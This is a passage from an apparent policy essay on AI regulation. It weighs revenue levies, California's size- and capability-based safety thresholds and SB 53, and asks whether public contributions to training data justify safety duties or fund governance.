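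A levy of 1.5 percent on all revenue from models, similar to Open Future's design, would cost the web company $300 million, the licensed-data company $60 million, the tuning firm $600,000 and the nonprofit nothing. The licensed-data company could fairly object to paying the same rate as the web company, since it used much less public content relative to its size and has already paid for its archives. A discount for licensed data would answer the objection but bring back the difficulty of measuring shares.

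The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, shows how a safety duty could depend on both a company's size and its system's capability. It lists several measures of size, including revenue above $500 million, training above 10²⁶ operations and more than $1 billion raised for AI development. The fundraising measure could cover a laboratory that has investors but no sales. A company must also control a system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

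A commission can update a threshold faster than a legislature can. But to avoid a repeat of the ABC case, it should have to publish its tests in advance and apply them to every company. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### What the commons argument would add

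The danger posed by AI systems already justifies safety duties. Basing those duties on the use of commons data adds no further justification and could weaken the law. A developer could claim that it had bought its data and so owed the public nothing, and a duty based on commons data would be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge than one based on preventing attacks.

The argument that the public helped build AI systems may still be useful politically, because companies often present regulation as interference with something they built alone. Sanders made this argument for the bill to create a public fund. It could win support for a tax or for public spending on access, even where lawmakers use sales to decide which companies the law covers. But if a legislature oversold the argument, people might expect personal payments, when most of the money from a workable levy would go to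 institutions.

Contributors can also reasonably claim a say in decisions about their own work, such as whether chatbots name their sources, how fast crawlers may collect pages and how a fund divides its money. A law could give Wikipedia editors and open-source maintainers seats on the fund's board. They have no stronger claim than anyone else to a say in who may use Mythos, because a cyberattack on a hospital would also harm patients who have never written anything online. A public body with members chosen to represent everyone at risk could set the rules for such access and hear appeals from applicants the company rejects.
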